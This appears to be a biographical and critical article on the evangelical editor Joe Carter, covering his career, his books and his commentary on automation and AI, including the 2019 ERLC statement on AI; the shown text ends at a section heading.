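# Joe Carter: his career as an evangelical editor, his books and his writing on artificial intelligence

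## From the Marine Corps to online journalism, up to 2011

Joe Carter is an American evangelical writer, editor and pastor. The Acton Institute lists him as a senior writer for The Gospel Coalition (TGC) and an associate pastor at McLean Bible Church in Arlington, Virginia. TGC, which the theologian D. A. Carson and the pastor Tim Keller started in 2004, is a ministry and online publisher in the broadly Reformed, or Calvinist, tradition. Carter has written about automation, and later about artificial intelligence, for an evangelical audience. He is not the Joe Carter whose home run won the 1993 World Series for the Toronto Blue Jays. The two are confused often enough that Delaney, reviewing Carter's book *How to Argue Like Jesus*, introduced him as "not the baseball player".

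Three other institutions come up repeatedly in his career. The Acton Institute is an American think tank that makes a religious case for free markets. The Southern Baptist Convention (SBC) is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, and the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) is its body for moral questions and public policy. Crossway's *Joe Carter*, a publisher's author page, lists him as working for TGC, Acton and the ERLC at once, but all of that came after 2011. The sources for the earlier years are mostly short author biographies that give many job titles but few dates, so the dates below come mainly from blog posts and news items of the time.

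### The Marine Corps and Evangelical Outpost

Carter spent fifteen years in the Marine Corps. According to The Org's *Joe Carter*, a professional profile, he was an avionics technician, maintaining the electronics in aircraft. In a 2011 post for First Things, an American journal of religion and public life, he wrote that he had left the Corps seven years earlier that month, which puts his departure in 2004 and his enlistment around 1989. He wrote that he had sat out three wars and, like most Marines, found it maddening to be away from the action. In a birthday tribute to the Corps on Patheos, a religion website, he said he missed his fellow Marines but not active duty. He also reprinted a 2004 blog entry about a day in the Marine Corps Martial Arts Program, which began at 5:50 a.m.

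Carter created the blog Evangelical Outpost while still in the Marine Corps. It was five years old in September 2008, according to Christianity Today's *Abandoning the Outpost* (2008), so he started it in about 2003. Christianity Today ranked it among the most prominent evangelical blogs. It won Best Religious Blog in the 2005 Weblog Awards, according to the back cover of Carter and Coleman's *How to Argue Like Jesus*.

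Carter also blogged about politics and military life, but writing about bioethics helped his career most. In June 2005 he linked to a piece on reproductive technology by Daniel McConchie of the Center for Bioethics and Human Dignity (CBHD), an evangelical think tank in Illinois. McConchie suggested that couples who took certain precautions could use in-vitro fertilization (IVF) without destroying embryos or exposing them to more risk than they would face in nature. The argument in Carter's comments section was so lively that Bates (2005), in *Is there a moral way to use in-vitro fertilization?*, closed comments on his own blog and sent his readers to Carter's.

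CBHD hired Carter that same year. The Washington Post described the hiring in a profile that Bioethics Today's *Evangelical Bioethics and the Web* quotes at length. Carter was living in Fort Worth, where he repaired fighter jet computers by day and wrote his blog in the evenings. Matthew Eppinette of CBHD read the blog and called him in for an interview. If Carter's own date for leaving the Marines is right, the repair work was a civilian job much like his old military one.

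The Post also quoted Glenn McGee, editor of the *American Journal of Bioethics*, who said he read the blog as cultural research, to learn what evangelicals were saying about topics such as the human papilloma virus. McGee evidently wrote the Bioethics Today post complaining that the newspaper had "spun" him as loving the site. His interest is still decent evidence of the blog's standing, since he treated Carter as a reliable guide to evangelical opinion, though not as a bioethicist.

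### Bioethics and politics

Carter also edited *The East Texas Tribune* sometime before September 2008. *Christianity Today* puts it next to the Marine Corps at the end of a list of his former employers, which only hints at an early date. The same list includes *World*, an evangelical news magazine, but not his role there.

Carter was a director of communications at CBHD, and the centre's quarterly, *Dignitas*, published his essay *Defining Dignity* in autumn 2005. The essay's argument about what makes a human life worth protecting may be an early root of his later interest in technology.

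He began by noting that some religious people support a right to abortion and some secular people want to ban therapeutic cloning research, so the labels "religious" and "secular" cannot fully explain who takes which side. Carter thought the real division was over the source of dignity, which he defined as being worthy of esteem or respect. In the theistic view, human life belongs to the Creator and has worth at every stage of development or decline because the Creator values it. In what he called the materialist view, a life has worth only if it meets a standard that people choose, such as reaching a certain point in pregnancy, being born, reaching the age of two (a position he ascribed to the philosopher Peter Singer), being conscious, or having a certain quality of life.

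Carter objected that whoever sets the test can also change it. He asked why people who accept the abortion of a child with Down's syndrome recoil from the Nazis' killing of children with the same condition. He also asked whether an Indian family may abort a daughter to avoid paying a dowry, if a couple may "selectively reduce" twins to save money. A theist, he argued, can say that only God, who gives life, may decide when to take it, and that governments hold a limited power to kill on those terms. He argued that a materialist has only the social contract or brute force, and no ground for calling either one right or wrong.

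The questions about consistency are the best part of the essay because they challenge anyone who draws a line. The division into two camps is much weaker. Carter left no room for a follower of Kant, who believes that persons have inherent dignity without basing that belief on God. He also credited the belief in inherent dignity with freedom and equality and blamed the rival view for slavery and Auschwitz, overlooking the many slaveholders who were devout theists.

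Carter wrote in this essay that dignity is something people recognize rather than earn. By that standard, a machine could not acquire human worth by becoming conscious or clever, but Carter did not draw that inference in 2005, and he did not mention machines or human enhancement in the essay. Evangelicals often base human dignity on the image of God, the biblical teaching that God made humans alone in his likeness, though Carter did not use that phrase in the essay.

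By the end of 2007 he had moved to the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobbying group in Washington. GetReligion's *Joe Carter* lists him as a director of communications. Cato Unbound gives his title as "director of online communications", and The Org gives nearly the same, so the narrower title is probably accurate.

From there he took a leave of absence to work for Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas and Baptist minister who was seeking the Republican presidential nomination. Sources again differ on his title. GetReligion and Cato Unbound call him Director of Research and Rapid Response. Catholic Online calls him Huckabee's "rapid-response man", the aide who answers attacks as they come in, while First Things' *What the Primaries Look Like from the Inside* (2008) describes him as head of the press office. The job lasted about a month, and he was back at the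 Family Research Council in January 2008. He came away with a low opinion of his party's leadership: "The establishment Republicans don't want some hillbilly preacher to be president."

### Culture11

Carter gave up Evangelical Outpost in September 2008, handing it to the Torrey Honors Institute at Biola University, a Christian university in California. He had come to think that the single-author blog was dying out. In his farewell post, quoted in Christianity Today, he predicted that writers would gather in "online collectives" around particular interests, as the political left had already done at the website Daily Kos. GodblogCon, the Christian bloggers' annual meeting, had just advertised him as a speaker, calling him "the Christian blogosphere's very own Bono". He was no longer on the programme by the time Christianity Today wondered how attendees, who mostly ran personal sites, would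 receive his forecast.

Carter was managing editor of Culture11, an online magazine and social network for "cultural conservatives", by which he meant conservatives who think culture matters more than politics. The former White House staffers Bill Bennett and David Kuo started it with David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and it launched in late August 2008. The name referred to eleven subjects, including technology. In *An Interview with Joe Carter* (2008), Carter said his job was to find good material and build the community, partly by getting bloggers to cross-post their work in a "diary" section. He also shared a blog with Kuo and wrote most of it.

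In the same interview, Carter described the first web as a one-way source of information and "Web 2.0", then a fashionable term, as a platform on which people took part. He thought the change shifted power "from a class of elites" to ordinary people. This was his most hopeful view of technology, and it fitted his own experience, since his blog had got him noticed and hired while he was fixing aircraft computers.

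### *How to Argue Like Jesus*

Carter was still at Culture11 when his first book, *How To Argue Like Jesus*, came out on 2 January 2009, according to a blog post of the same title (Chediak, 2009). He wrote it with John Coleman, a former intercollegiate speech champion who was then studying at Harvard, and the evangelical publisher Crossway published the 174-page book. The idea came from an article in which the philosopher Dallas Willard called Jesus the greatest thinker of the human race. Carter decided that Jesus must also have been the most effective persuader in history, and that ordinary people could learn from his methods. In the 2008 interview, Carter said the book was not a scholarly work and was meant for businesspeople, lawyers, stay-at-home mothers and students.

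*How to Argue like Jesus* looks for categories from classical rhetoric in the Gospels. Its chapter list on Perlego opens with Aristotle's three means of persuasion: pathos (appeal to emotion), logos (appeal to reason) and ethos (the speaker's character). The list continues with chapters on narrative and imagery and on discipleship, then a set of rules of thumb titled "Heavenly Heuristics". The case studies at the end include a Hollywood film and a political speech from the 1960s.

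The Sadducees, a Jewish party that denied the resurrection of the dead, asked Jesus about a woman who had married seven brothers in turn. They wanted to know whose wife she would be when the dead rose. In *How to Argue Like Jesus*, Carter and Coleman treat this as an either/or argument, which offers a fixed set of choices and challenges the other side to pick one. Eutsler, reviewing the book for the *Pneuma Review*, thought the Sadducees were more likely arguing from evidence, because they could find no resurrection in the Torah, and that Jesus won by showing them where the Torah implied it. The Gospel text partly supports both readings, but neither covers the whole of Jesus's answer. He first says that the risen do not marry, which rejects the choices offered, and then quotes God's words to Moses from Exodus.

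Eutsler liked the book overall, especially its treatment of ethos, and recommended it as a short primer. But he thought it sometimes used Scripture out of context. He found the discipleship chapter sound but off topic, because it covers small groups and the training of followers but not how to persuade someone to become a disciple. The reviewer in Religion & Liberty Online's *Book Review*, who had taught college composition and rhetoric for thirteen years, did not share this objection and read the chapter as a study of the persuasive power of small communities.

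He did raise a harder problem, which is that the book says too little about Jesus' outright statement that he used parables partly to keep some listeners from understanding. This affects the book's thesis. Eutsler reports that Carter and Coleman explain Jesus' preference for parables by their persuasive power, but if some parables were meant to conceal, persuasion can be only part of the explanation.

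Matheson, a general reader who had hoped for help with discussions at home and his career, found the title "more hook than substance" after three chapters of Aristotle. Some of the warmer notices came from people connected to Carter. Religion & Liberty Online belongs to the Acton Institute, where he later worked, and one of the back-cover endorsements is from John Mark Reynolds, founder of the institute that had just taken over his blog. Eutsler's review is the most useful because he names the passages he disputes.

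### *First Things*

Carter was posting on the website of First Things by about September 2009, and his biographies from the period call him its web editor or online editor. He compiled a daily roundup on culture, politics and religion, wrote short commentary, and argued with readers, at one point over whether the magazine's mission was to advance a "religiously informed public philosophy". He also taught journalism as an adjunct professor at Patrick Henry College in Virginia. In *Mere-O Chats*, a podcast from April 2010, Anderson said that Carter had built an audience and won a book contract, then chosen to "reinvent himself as an editor".

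Two of his columns for the magazine deal directly with technology, and the first is much gloomier than his explanation of Web 2.0 two years earlier. First Things' *Joe Carter's False God* (2010) records that in September 2010 he compared the five daily prayers of Muslims with his own habit of stopping five times an hour for e-mail. He borrowed the theologian J. I. Packer's test that whatever controls a person's life is in effect the god that person worships. By that test, he wrote, many Christians worship information technology.

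In his column *Unplugging the Info-Tech God*, Carter proposed a weekly Sabbath from devices and admitted that his own had gone badly. A few weeks in, he got lost on the way to a friend's house, carrying a switched-off phone and worrying about whether using it for directions would break the rules. He decided that he had turned a day of rest into a legal code and quoted Jesus to correct himself: "The Sabbath was made for man, not man for the Sabbath". His complaint was about devotion to technology, and he had no objection to the phone as a tool.

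The second column returned to the subject that had got him hired in 2005. In First Things' *38 Ways to Make a Baby*, Carter counted one way to make a baby until the late 1970s, two after the birth of Louise Brown, the first "test tube baby", in 1978, and thirty-eight by the time he was writing. First Things' *On the Square Today* (2011) dates the column to September 2011. Before the 1970s, he argued, reproductive technology mostly meant preventing conception, with tools that ranged from thermometers to the Pill, and most people understood how these worked and could judge whether using them was ethical. He worried that people were now using newer methods, such as ICSI, GIFT and ZIFT, that they could neither explain nor morally assess. This complaint differs from the one about e-mail and would apply to any technology that spreads faster than the public's understanding of it.

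He was still posting at First Things in about November 2011, when he wrote about the failure of a Mississippi "personhood" amendment that would have given legal personhood to human embryos from fertilization. According to The Org, he started as an editor at TGC in January 2012.

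## Editor, commentator and pastor since 2012

For several years Carter had four jobs at once. In 2016 he was an editor at TGC, a senior editor at the Acton Institute, a communications specialist at the ERLC and an adjunct professor of journalism at Patrick Henry College. The biography attached to *The NIV Lifehacks Bible*, a Bible Gateway interview about a Bible he had edited, lists all four posts, as does HarperCollins Christian Publishing.

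Of these jobs, Carter's teaching post came first and the ERLC last. He was already at the college in August 2010, when he published *Our Unevenly Distributed Future* on Patheos. He joined TGC in January 2012 and was at Acton by September 2013, when the Baptist news report *ERLC adds 5 new staff members*, in Biblical Recorder, listed him as a senior editor there (misnaming it the "Action Institute").

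### Titles and dates

The ERLC announced on 11 September 2013 that Carter would be its director of communications. He worked in the Washington office, while Dan Darling, the new vice president of communications, worked in Nashville. Russell Moore, who had become the ERLC's president that June, called Carter a man with "gospel in his heart, his gut, and his spine".

Carter had made his name with a blog and was an obvious hire for the ERLC, which was moving its work online when he arrived. Baptist Press reported that the trustees passed a $3.19 million budget with no money for broadcast airtime and almost none for print. The ERLC had just ended a radio programme that took more than a tenth of the previous year's budget, and it was closing its magazine. Its redesigned website had gone live the day before the announcement. Moore told the trustees that the staff could now track who was using their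 material and for what.

By mid-2016 Carter was a "communications specialist", the title most biographies use. An older author page at Ligonier, a Reformed teaching ministry, still lists him as director of communications. He probably held both titles in different years, but it is unclear when or why the ERLC changed his title.

It is less clear when these jobs ended. The biography at the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market think tank that published his articles in October 2018 and February 2019, still lists all four. The Org lists Acton, the ERLC and Patrick Henry College as past jobs. The ERLC's current author page mentions his books and his church but no job at the ERLC, and Acton's gives him no Acton title. The evidence that he was a senior editor at Acton therefore comes from outside biographies, though they agree with one another. He may have given up these jobs when he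 became a pastor in 2019, but no source connects the two.

At TGC he went from editor to senior writer, the title on his TGC profile. A short biography from Eternal Perspective Ministries lists him as both a TGC editor and an associate pastor, so he probably became senior writer after he entered the ministry.

### Explaining the news

Much of Carter's work in these years consisted of explainers. In The FAQs, a TGC series, he briefly answered questions a churchgoer might ask about a current event. One instalment, "What Christians Should Know About the Alt-Right", which ChurchLeaders also carried, covered the loose far-right movement that became widely known around the 2016 election. The series is for people who have seen a name in the news and need to know what it means before they can form an opinion.

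He wrote similar pieces for other outlets, including Crosswalk, a Christian website that carries several from 2017 and 2018. Two covered DACA, the programme that protects from deportation some immigrants who came to the United States as children. Others dealt with a religious freedom case in Minnesota, the fall in the abortion rate and the evacuation of Dunkirk. The ERLC used the same format for *Supreme Court hears oral arguments in major religious liberty case*, published the day after the hearing. The article, whose first heading was "What's the case about?", explained the dispute over a Missouri church preschool that was refused a state grant to resurface its playground with scrap tyres.

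A March 2015 post on Acton's blog shows the strengths and weaknesses of the method. Carter published it the day Scott Walker, the governor of Wisconsin, signed a bill making his state the twenty-fifth with a "right-to-work" law. Carter first asked what such a law is, and answered that it guarantees that nobody can be compelled to join a labour union, or pay dues to one, as a condition of employment. The answer is clear and quick, but it is how supporters describe the law. A union would say that the law forbids it to agree with an employer that everyone it bargains for must share the cost. A reader who sees only Carter's definition gets one side of the argument without knowing that there is another.

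### Economics at Acton

Carter's archive at Acton has at least 151 pages of posts. In March 2015 he covered the Justice Department's report on the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, a racist chant by University of Oklahoma students, and figures on violence against women worldwide. He also asked what business owners should do when the courts do not respect their consciences, which he called "judicial tyranny". In many posts he introduces someone else's work, such as Robert G. Kennedy's account of Catholic teaching on tax, which holds that citizens have a duty to support their government and that the government has a duty to respect their property.

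His posts on trade make the free-market case one would expect at Acton. In "Protectionism keeps making Americans poorer", from spring 2019, Carter began with a New York Times report on President Trump's tariffs on imported washing machines. Washing machines became more expensive, as economists would predict. Clothes dryers also went up by $92 in a year, although the tariff was on washers. People usually buy the two together, so sellers could probably spread the increase across both.

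The dryers are a good example because voters would not have expected that cost, but they do not prove the claim in the title. The buyer loses an extra $92 on a dryer, while part of that money goes to American manufacturers and perhaps their workers. To show that the country as a whole is poorer, Carter would have to weigh the loss against those gains. Most economists think the loss is larger, though a price rise alone does not prove it.

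He was less careful with opponents. That spring the theologian David Bentley Hart defended socialism in the New York Times, and Carter replied with "David Bentley Hart's sophomoric defense of socialism". He opened with the economist Tyler Cowen's question about whether a Christian should show so much contempt for other people, and called Hart's article a "sneering diatribe". Carter's use of "sophomoric" was also discourteous, and Hart's manners have no bearing on whether he was right about socialism.

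Carter wrote an article for the Foundation for Economic Education on seven statistics about income and poverty from a census report. Carter, a former Marine who served in an all-volunteer force, also argued there that conscription is unjust whether or not it includes women.

### Criticism of religion reporting

Carter also wrote for GetReligion, a website about how journalists cover religion. His biography there doesn't mention the ERLC, so he was probably writing for it before September 2013. He called a *Daily News* story about a man starting a church in Brooklyn the worst religion story of the year and compared it to an exchange in the comedy *Billy Madison*. Later that month he returned to the story and asked what the reporter could have done right. He said he disliked writing harsh reviews but found it frustrating to see "an interesting story mangled by shoddy reporting".

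Another column began with a parody of reporters who write up ordinary church life as exotic. Every week, Carter wrote, Christians around the world engage in "a peculiar practice" of correcting one another over things known as "sins", a process first outlined by "a popular religious leader named Jesus". Elsewhere he quoted the sociologist Peter Berger, who doubted that anti-Christian bias explained why the secular press paid less attention to the persecution of Christians. Berger thought it more likely that many otherwise well-informed journalists knew less about religion.

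Carter was also pleased with some coverage. He had asked for more and deeper coverage of "hipster churches", and when the reporter Michelle Boorstein wrote about them the next month, he credited her with granting at least part of his request. His general remedy was "Slow News", by analogy with slow food. The advice is sound, but he did not always follow it. The right-to-work explainer appeared on the day the governor signed the law, and he reported on a Supreme Court order within hours of its release, in a case about Notre Dame's objections to the contraception mandate.

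### McLean Bible Church

Before he joined a church's staff, Carter was helping to start Grace Hills Church in Herndon, Virginia, according to *NIV LIFEHACKS BIBLE*, Servants of Grace's review of the Bible he edited. The Org dates his job as associate pastor at McLean Bible Church to September 2019.

Sources also differ on his title there. TGC, Acton, Crossway and Ligonier's newer page list him as an associate pastor, and Ligonier's page also calls him "Rev." The ERLC's author page and Preach It, Teach It list him as an executive pastor at the church's Arlington campus. These may be different jobs, since an executive pastor usually runs a church's staff and administration. The biographies with "executive pastor" look older, because they describe him as an editor at TGC or name the earlier edition of his Bible. If they are older, he either changed jobs within the church or began with a title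 that The Org does not record.

Sources also disagree on a smaller point, his training. Crossway says his degree from Midwestern Baptist Theological Seminary is a Master of Divinity, the usual qualification for a pastor, while The Org lists a master's in theological studies, which is normally shorter and more academic. The Org also includes a bachelor's degree in liberal studies from Excelsior University.

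### The *NIV Lifehacks Bible*

In June 2016 the Christian publisher Zondervan released the *NIV Lifehacks Bible*, with Carter as general editor. A "lifehack" is a tip or shortcut for doing something more efficiently. Faith News' *‘NIV Lifehacks Bible’ Provides Practical Tools* describes the book as the full text of the New International Version with 365 short articles on thirty habits, for busy, distracted Christians. Bible Gateway lists article titles such as "4 Tips for Finding Time to Pray" and "7 Questions for Recognizing Intentional Sins", which read like titles of his explainers.

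Carter told Bible Gateway that he had hated the checklists the Marines made him use, because he thought his superiors did not trust him to do the job. He later decided that a checklist frees the mind from having to remember the next step, and began writing his own.

Evangelicals are likely to object that this is legalism, and Carter said he used to think so himself. He defined legalism as the belief that keeping rules can earn God's favour. By that definition, someone who prays at set times out of love for God is not a legalist. He pointed out that King David, on his deathbed, told Solomon to keep God's laws and commands, and that many believers would call the same advice legalistic from a pastor. In Carter's view, the Holy Spirit makes people holy, rather than the habits themselves, but Christians still have to do the work.

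This answers the theological charge well, but there is also a practical charge, which Carter had made himself. In his 2010 Patheos essay he warned that do-it-yourself tools, though useful for evangelism, could encourage a mentality that reduces the gospel to "a series of techniques". A Bible with 365 articles of tips runs the same risk, even if its editor has the theology right.

The *NIV Spiritual Habits Bible* seems to be a new edition under a plainer name. The publisher's description of *NIV, Spiritual Habits Bible* has the same 365 articles and thirty habits, and in newer biographies it has taken the place of the earlier title. In The Gospel Coalition's *Sneak Peek*, Carter said that it has more than a thousand suggestions and that nobody should try them all. He hoped that each reader would take up at least eight, one from each of its main categories. He also listed treating spiritual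 disciplines as a checklist among the common mistakes, which goes some way to meeting the practical objection. (He was finishing a book on AI and the Christian faith at the time.)

The sample entry pairs Psalm 86 with advice on keeping a spiritual journal. Carter admits that the Bible does not mention the practice, but reasons that David, who wrote down his prayers and reflections, probably gained more from the Psalms than any later reader. He then gives four tips, explaining that a journal needs no literary skill, that there is no wrong method or subject, and that half the benefit comes from rereading old entries. The advice is sensible, but it owes little to the psalm, which is a prayer for help.

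### *The Life and Faith Field Guide for Parents*

Harvest House Publishers released Carter's next book, the 304-page *The Life and Faith Field Guide for Parents*, in February 2019. According to the publisher, Christian parents want their children to have good character and wisdom but may not know what to do beyond "hoping and praying". The book offers fifty ways to build a child's faith and character.

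A reader's review in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* lists sections on skills and habits for reading the Bible, relating to God and to other people, making decisions, health, character, culture, conflict and evangelism. Each takes the parent through the subject step by step. The part on the Bible, for example, explains how to read it and sorts its contents into categories, so a parent can learn the method before teaching it. The Gospel Coalition also saw the book as a tool for "growing parents" and judged that it met its aim, though it was reviewing one of its own editors.

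### *Scrolling Ourselves to Death*

Carter wrote only one chapter of *Scrolling Ourselves to Death*, which Goodreads lists among his books. Brett McCracken and Ivan Mesa of The Gospel Coalition (TGC) edited the collection, which has fifteen contributors. Crossway gives its publication date as 15 April 2025. The book applies Neil Postman's ideas to smartphones and social media. Postman's *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) argued that television was turning public discussion into entertainment. Carter's chapter, "From the Clock to the Smartphone: A Brief History of Belief-Changing Technologies", is on pages 33 to 46, according to the contents list in TGC's sample of the book.

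Carter starts from the view that technology is not neutral. Harsh (2025), in *Nicholas Harsh’s Review of SCROLLING OURSELVES TO DEATH*, quotes him calling it "a medium with inherent biases" that can shape people's perceptions and values without anyone intending it. In his 2010 column on e-mail, Carter blamed his own devotion to his devices, but here he also puts part of the blame on the devices themselves.

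The chapter then examines how a series of inventions changed what people find believable and how they think about God. Larry Locke, a business professor who reviewed the book for Christian Scholars, says the part on communication describes messages getting shorter and less intellectual, from the hour-long television programme to the thirty-second sound bite. Carter argues that this has weakened Christians' understanding of the gospel and helped to produce a consumer Christianity. He also writes that putting religious material online has made it easy to reach but risks "trivializing religious engagement" (p. 42, quoted in Gilbert 2026, *Resurrection Power Amidst Digital Death*), since believers may come to scroll past it like anything else.

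Carter wants churches to be bold and imaginative in online ministry, according to the preacher who reviews books as Dive In, Dig Deep. Carter does not tell Christians to give up their phones. Shelf Reflection's review of *Scrolling Ourselves to Death* quotes a passage that is very probably his, though it does not name the contributor: "the call isn't to abandon technology, but to bring it under Christ's lordship".

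Locke thought that many of the essays were too short, had too few references to prove their case, and ignored people who disagree. The complaint fits Carter's chapter, which covers the clock to the smartphone in fourteen pages. Showing that an invention changed people's beliefs is much harder than showing that beliefs changed after it arrived, because wealth, schooling and politics were changing too. The trend towards brevity is also less steady than Carter suggests, since podcasts that run for two or three hours reach large audiences on the same phones. Locke added that many of the contributors criticize podcasts and other digital media while relying on them to spread their own message. Carter is open to that charge because he has written numbered lists and short answers for the web for most of his career, but he also knows from experience how much a short format leaves out.

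## How automation and AI entered his commentary

Carter's writing on automation started with jobs, including his own. He wrote *In 60 years robots have only eliminated one industry* for Religion & Liberty Online, the Acton Institute's blog. In it he joked that people often told him a trained monkey could do a journalist's work, and said robots had worried him more because he kept hearing that machines were taking over journalism, along with shepherding, telemarketing and bartending. He then explained why he had stopped worrying, using evidence from a working paper that James Bessen of Boston University School of Law wrote in about 2016. The post is undated, but the paper's date suggests it is probably from the later 2010s.

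### Automation and jobs

Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one occupation since 1950, the elevator operator. Carter's headline calls this an "industry", which is broader than an occupation. Other occupations vanished for other reasons. Demand for boarding-house keepers disappeared, and newer technology made the telegraph obsolete. Telegraph operators also lost their jobs to machines, but Bessen left them out because the machines replaced the whole service.

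Most automation takes over only part of a job, and Bessen argued that this need not reduce employment. In the nineteenth century machines took over 98 percent of the labour of weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose, because cloth became cheap and people bought far more of it. If each yard needs a fiftieth of the labour, customers must buy fifty times as much cloth to keep the same number of weavers at work. Bessen's modern example was the cash machine, which made bank branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and from 2000 the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2 percent a year.

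Carter acknowledged that partial automation can eliminate jobs too, but he thought that overall it moves people from routine tasks to skilled ones. He wrote that there are fewer elevator operators and more elevator designers, engineers and repairmen. He gave no numbers to support this, and operators who lose their jobs rarely become engineers.

Carter also made a moral argument. Christians too often treat a job as good in itself, he wrote, at least if it pays a living wage, when some jobs fill a neighbour's bank account while "crushing their soul". He had no nostalgia for mind-numbing or back-breaking work. If machines took over dangerous, dirty and demoralizing work, he argued, people could use their God-given abilities for something better.

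Carter's argument holds only if machines take the dull tasks and leave the interesting ones to people. AI now writes articles and software, the kind of "creative, high-skilled" work he expected people to move into. In a 2026 talk for The Gospel Coalition, his colleague Collin Hansen said that AI was already disrupting fields from medicine and law to accounting and marketing. He said friends had put up websites that five years earlier would have taken years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. These are one editor's impressions, not employment figures. Cheaper websites could create more work, as cheaper cloth did, or people could make them without hiring a web developer.

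The bank teller example has not held up well. Teller jobs grew for years under partial automation, then shrank because customers moved to banking on their phones and banks closed branches. American banks now employ far fewer tellers than when Bessen wrote.

Carter returned to the subject in *Automation and the future of work and welfare*, which introduced a 2018 conference talk by Victor Claar, an affiliate scholar at Acton. He asked whether there would be enough work left for people and what losing it would do to them, but left the answers to Claar.

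### The evangelical statement of 2019

On 11 April 2019 the ERLC released "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles" at an event in Washington. Jason Thacker, the ERLC's creative director, led the nine-month project. About 65 evangelical leaders signed at first, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), or nearly 70, according to Strode's *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (2019). The ERLC now gives the number as over 70, so some people probably signed later.

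The statement's twelve articles cover subjects such as medicine, work, privacy and war, and each contains an affirmation and a denial. ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a later guide for churches, reprints the text. The signers affirmed that people show their God-given creativity when they develop AI, and denied that its use is morally neutral. They also denied that technology should ever be "assigned a level of human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency". Carter's 2005 essay on dignity had taken a similar view.

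There is no evidence that Carter signed the statement or helped to write it. Strode, Christianity Today and the ERLC did not name him among the signers, but their lists are partial, so he may have signed it. He may still have been on the ERLC's staff at the time.

He very probably did write "What Christians Should Know About Artificial Intelligence", which appeared the following week, since it belongs to *The FAQs*, the series he wrote for The Gospel Coalition. An unsigned ERLC explainer on the statement opens with the same question, "What just happened?", and contains almost word for word the same definition of machine learning and passage on self-driving cars. Carter may have written both, or one writer may have borrowed from the other.

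### Narrow AI, general AI and learning

Carter began with the computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". He warned that the term has no standard definition, because people disagree about what intelligence is. He then divided AI into general and narrow. General AI could do "many or all" of the intellectual tasks a human can do, including understanding context and making judgements based on it. He said it existed only in science fiction and that nobody knew whether it was possible. He thought that even if it were, such a machine would probably not be sentient, though he did not say why. Narrow AI can do a more limited range of tasks and cannot understand context. In his view, combining several narrow functions still produces narrow AI.

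This part of the article has aged the most. Current chatbots can follow a long conversation, work out what a vague request probably means, and move from tax law to computer code in the same session. Philosophers can still argue about whether that counts as understanding, but "lacks the ability to understand context" no longer describes what the machines can do. By Carter's wording, a machine that does "many" human tasks might already qualify as general AI. Some Southern Baptists disagree. *Cultivating wisdom for the age of AI*, from the denomination's North American Mission Board, classes every AI system yet made as narrow, including the generative ones. Used this way, the label conveys little information, because it covers both a thermostat that adjusts to the weather and a program that can draft a sermon.

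Carter's account of learning was inconsistent even in 2019. He wrote that a machine must be able to learn in order to qualify as AI, then two sentences later that not all AI involves machine learning. He described a training stage, in which a machine takes in data and generalizes from the examples, and an inference stage, in which it uses algorithms to draw conclusions.

In his example of face recognition, programmers feed in thousands or millions of pictures and teach the machine to expect certain properties, such as the average distance between nose and eyes. The computer may then break the images into small sections and look for patterns of colour and shading. This account mixes two methods. In older systems, engineers chose which measurements mattered, while a modern neural network finds useful patterns for itself during training. Carter also wrote that a program gets better through "training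 and inference", but inference normally means applying what the program has already learned, which does not improve it.

### Uses, harms and moral machines

Carter looked mainly to medicine for the benefits of AI. AI might make MRI scans much faster without losing the accuracy doctors need. Hospitals could then do more scans each day, and doctors could order an MRI instead of an X-ray or CT scan, sparing the patient some radiation. He thought voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa were a time-saving novelty for most people but could give those with disabilities more independence.

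His first example of harm was China, where the government was using cameras and facial recognition to identify and track 1.4 billion people. His second was a lawsuit in which the US Department of Housing and Urban Development alleged that Facebook's AI-enhanced system let advertisers restrict who saw their ads by race, religion or national origin. The examples work well together because the second extends the concern about AI abuse beyond authoritarian governments to housing advertisements.

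Carter next discussed "artificial moral agents", machines whose behaviour has a moral side. He used a four-part classification that the Dartmouth College philosopher James Moor published in 2006, crediting it to "James Moore". An ethical-impact agent is any machine that helps or harms people, animals or the environment, intentionally or not. An implicit ethical agent is one whose makers have constrained it to avoid bad outcomes, and an explicit ethical agent has algorithms for acting ethically. A full ethical agent would be ethical as humans are, with free will, consciousness and intentions.

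Carter expected most AI machines to have some ethical impact and few, if any, to become full ethical agents, so his main concern was with the two categories in between, implicit and explicit agents. A self-driving car that simply brakes for pedestrians is an implicit agent, while one that weighs the likely deaths on each side is closer to an explicit agent, though Carter admitted that the line is hard to draw. He left open whether a car that cannot avoid a collision should always minimize deaths or put its passengers first.

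His terms conflict with the statement he was explaining, whose third article says that technology "is not a moral agent" and that humans alone bear responsibility for moral decisions. The conflict is mostly about wording, since a car can follow a moral rule without being to blame for anything, and the ERLC's own explainer also calls self-driving cars artificial moral agents. The one substantive difference is that Carter doubted a machine could ever be a full ethical agent, while the signers ruled it out for any AI "that will ever be created".

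Carter also worried about how machines might affect their users' morals. Sex dolls had been sold in the United States since at least the late 1960s, and newer robots could move, express emotions and hold simple conversations. He argued that they could reduce men's empathy by teaching them to treat women, and sometimes children, as objects. This was a prediction, and he cited no study of users to support it. He referred readers to another instalment in the series, "Christians and the Moral Threat of Sex Robots".

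In 2019, Carter had not foreseen machines that could keep people company through text alone, but conversation turned out to matter more than a robot's body. The Gospel Coalition's *Can You Rely on AI for Theology?* cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 72 percent of teenagers had used AI as a companion, and a third said they would rather discuss serious matters with it than with a person.

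He ended by calling on Christians to make the most of AI's benefits, limit its dangers and "take the lead on the question of machine morality". He then quoted Thacker, who said that the framework for doing so comes from God's Word and not from corporations or governments. Neither explained how to get from that framework to a rule for the car. David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, made a similar complaint about the ERLC statement. He called it "a pioneering move" but told Christianity Today that it was stronger on theology and theory than on the practical problems of new technology. In an article excerpted in WashU's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence*, another evangelical, the AI scientist Joshua Swamidass, wrote that the statement disappointed him.

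Thacker replied to the critics in ERLC's *Nine months later* that the drafters had kept the document short and wanted it to be timeless. That is a fair defence of a statement of principles, but it is less help to Carter, whose job was to tell churchgoers what to think about the cars and cameras already in use.

### The ChatGPT column

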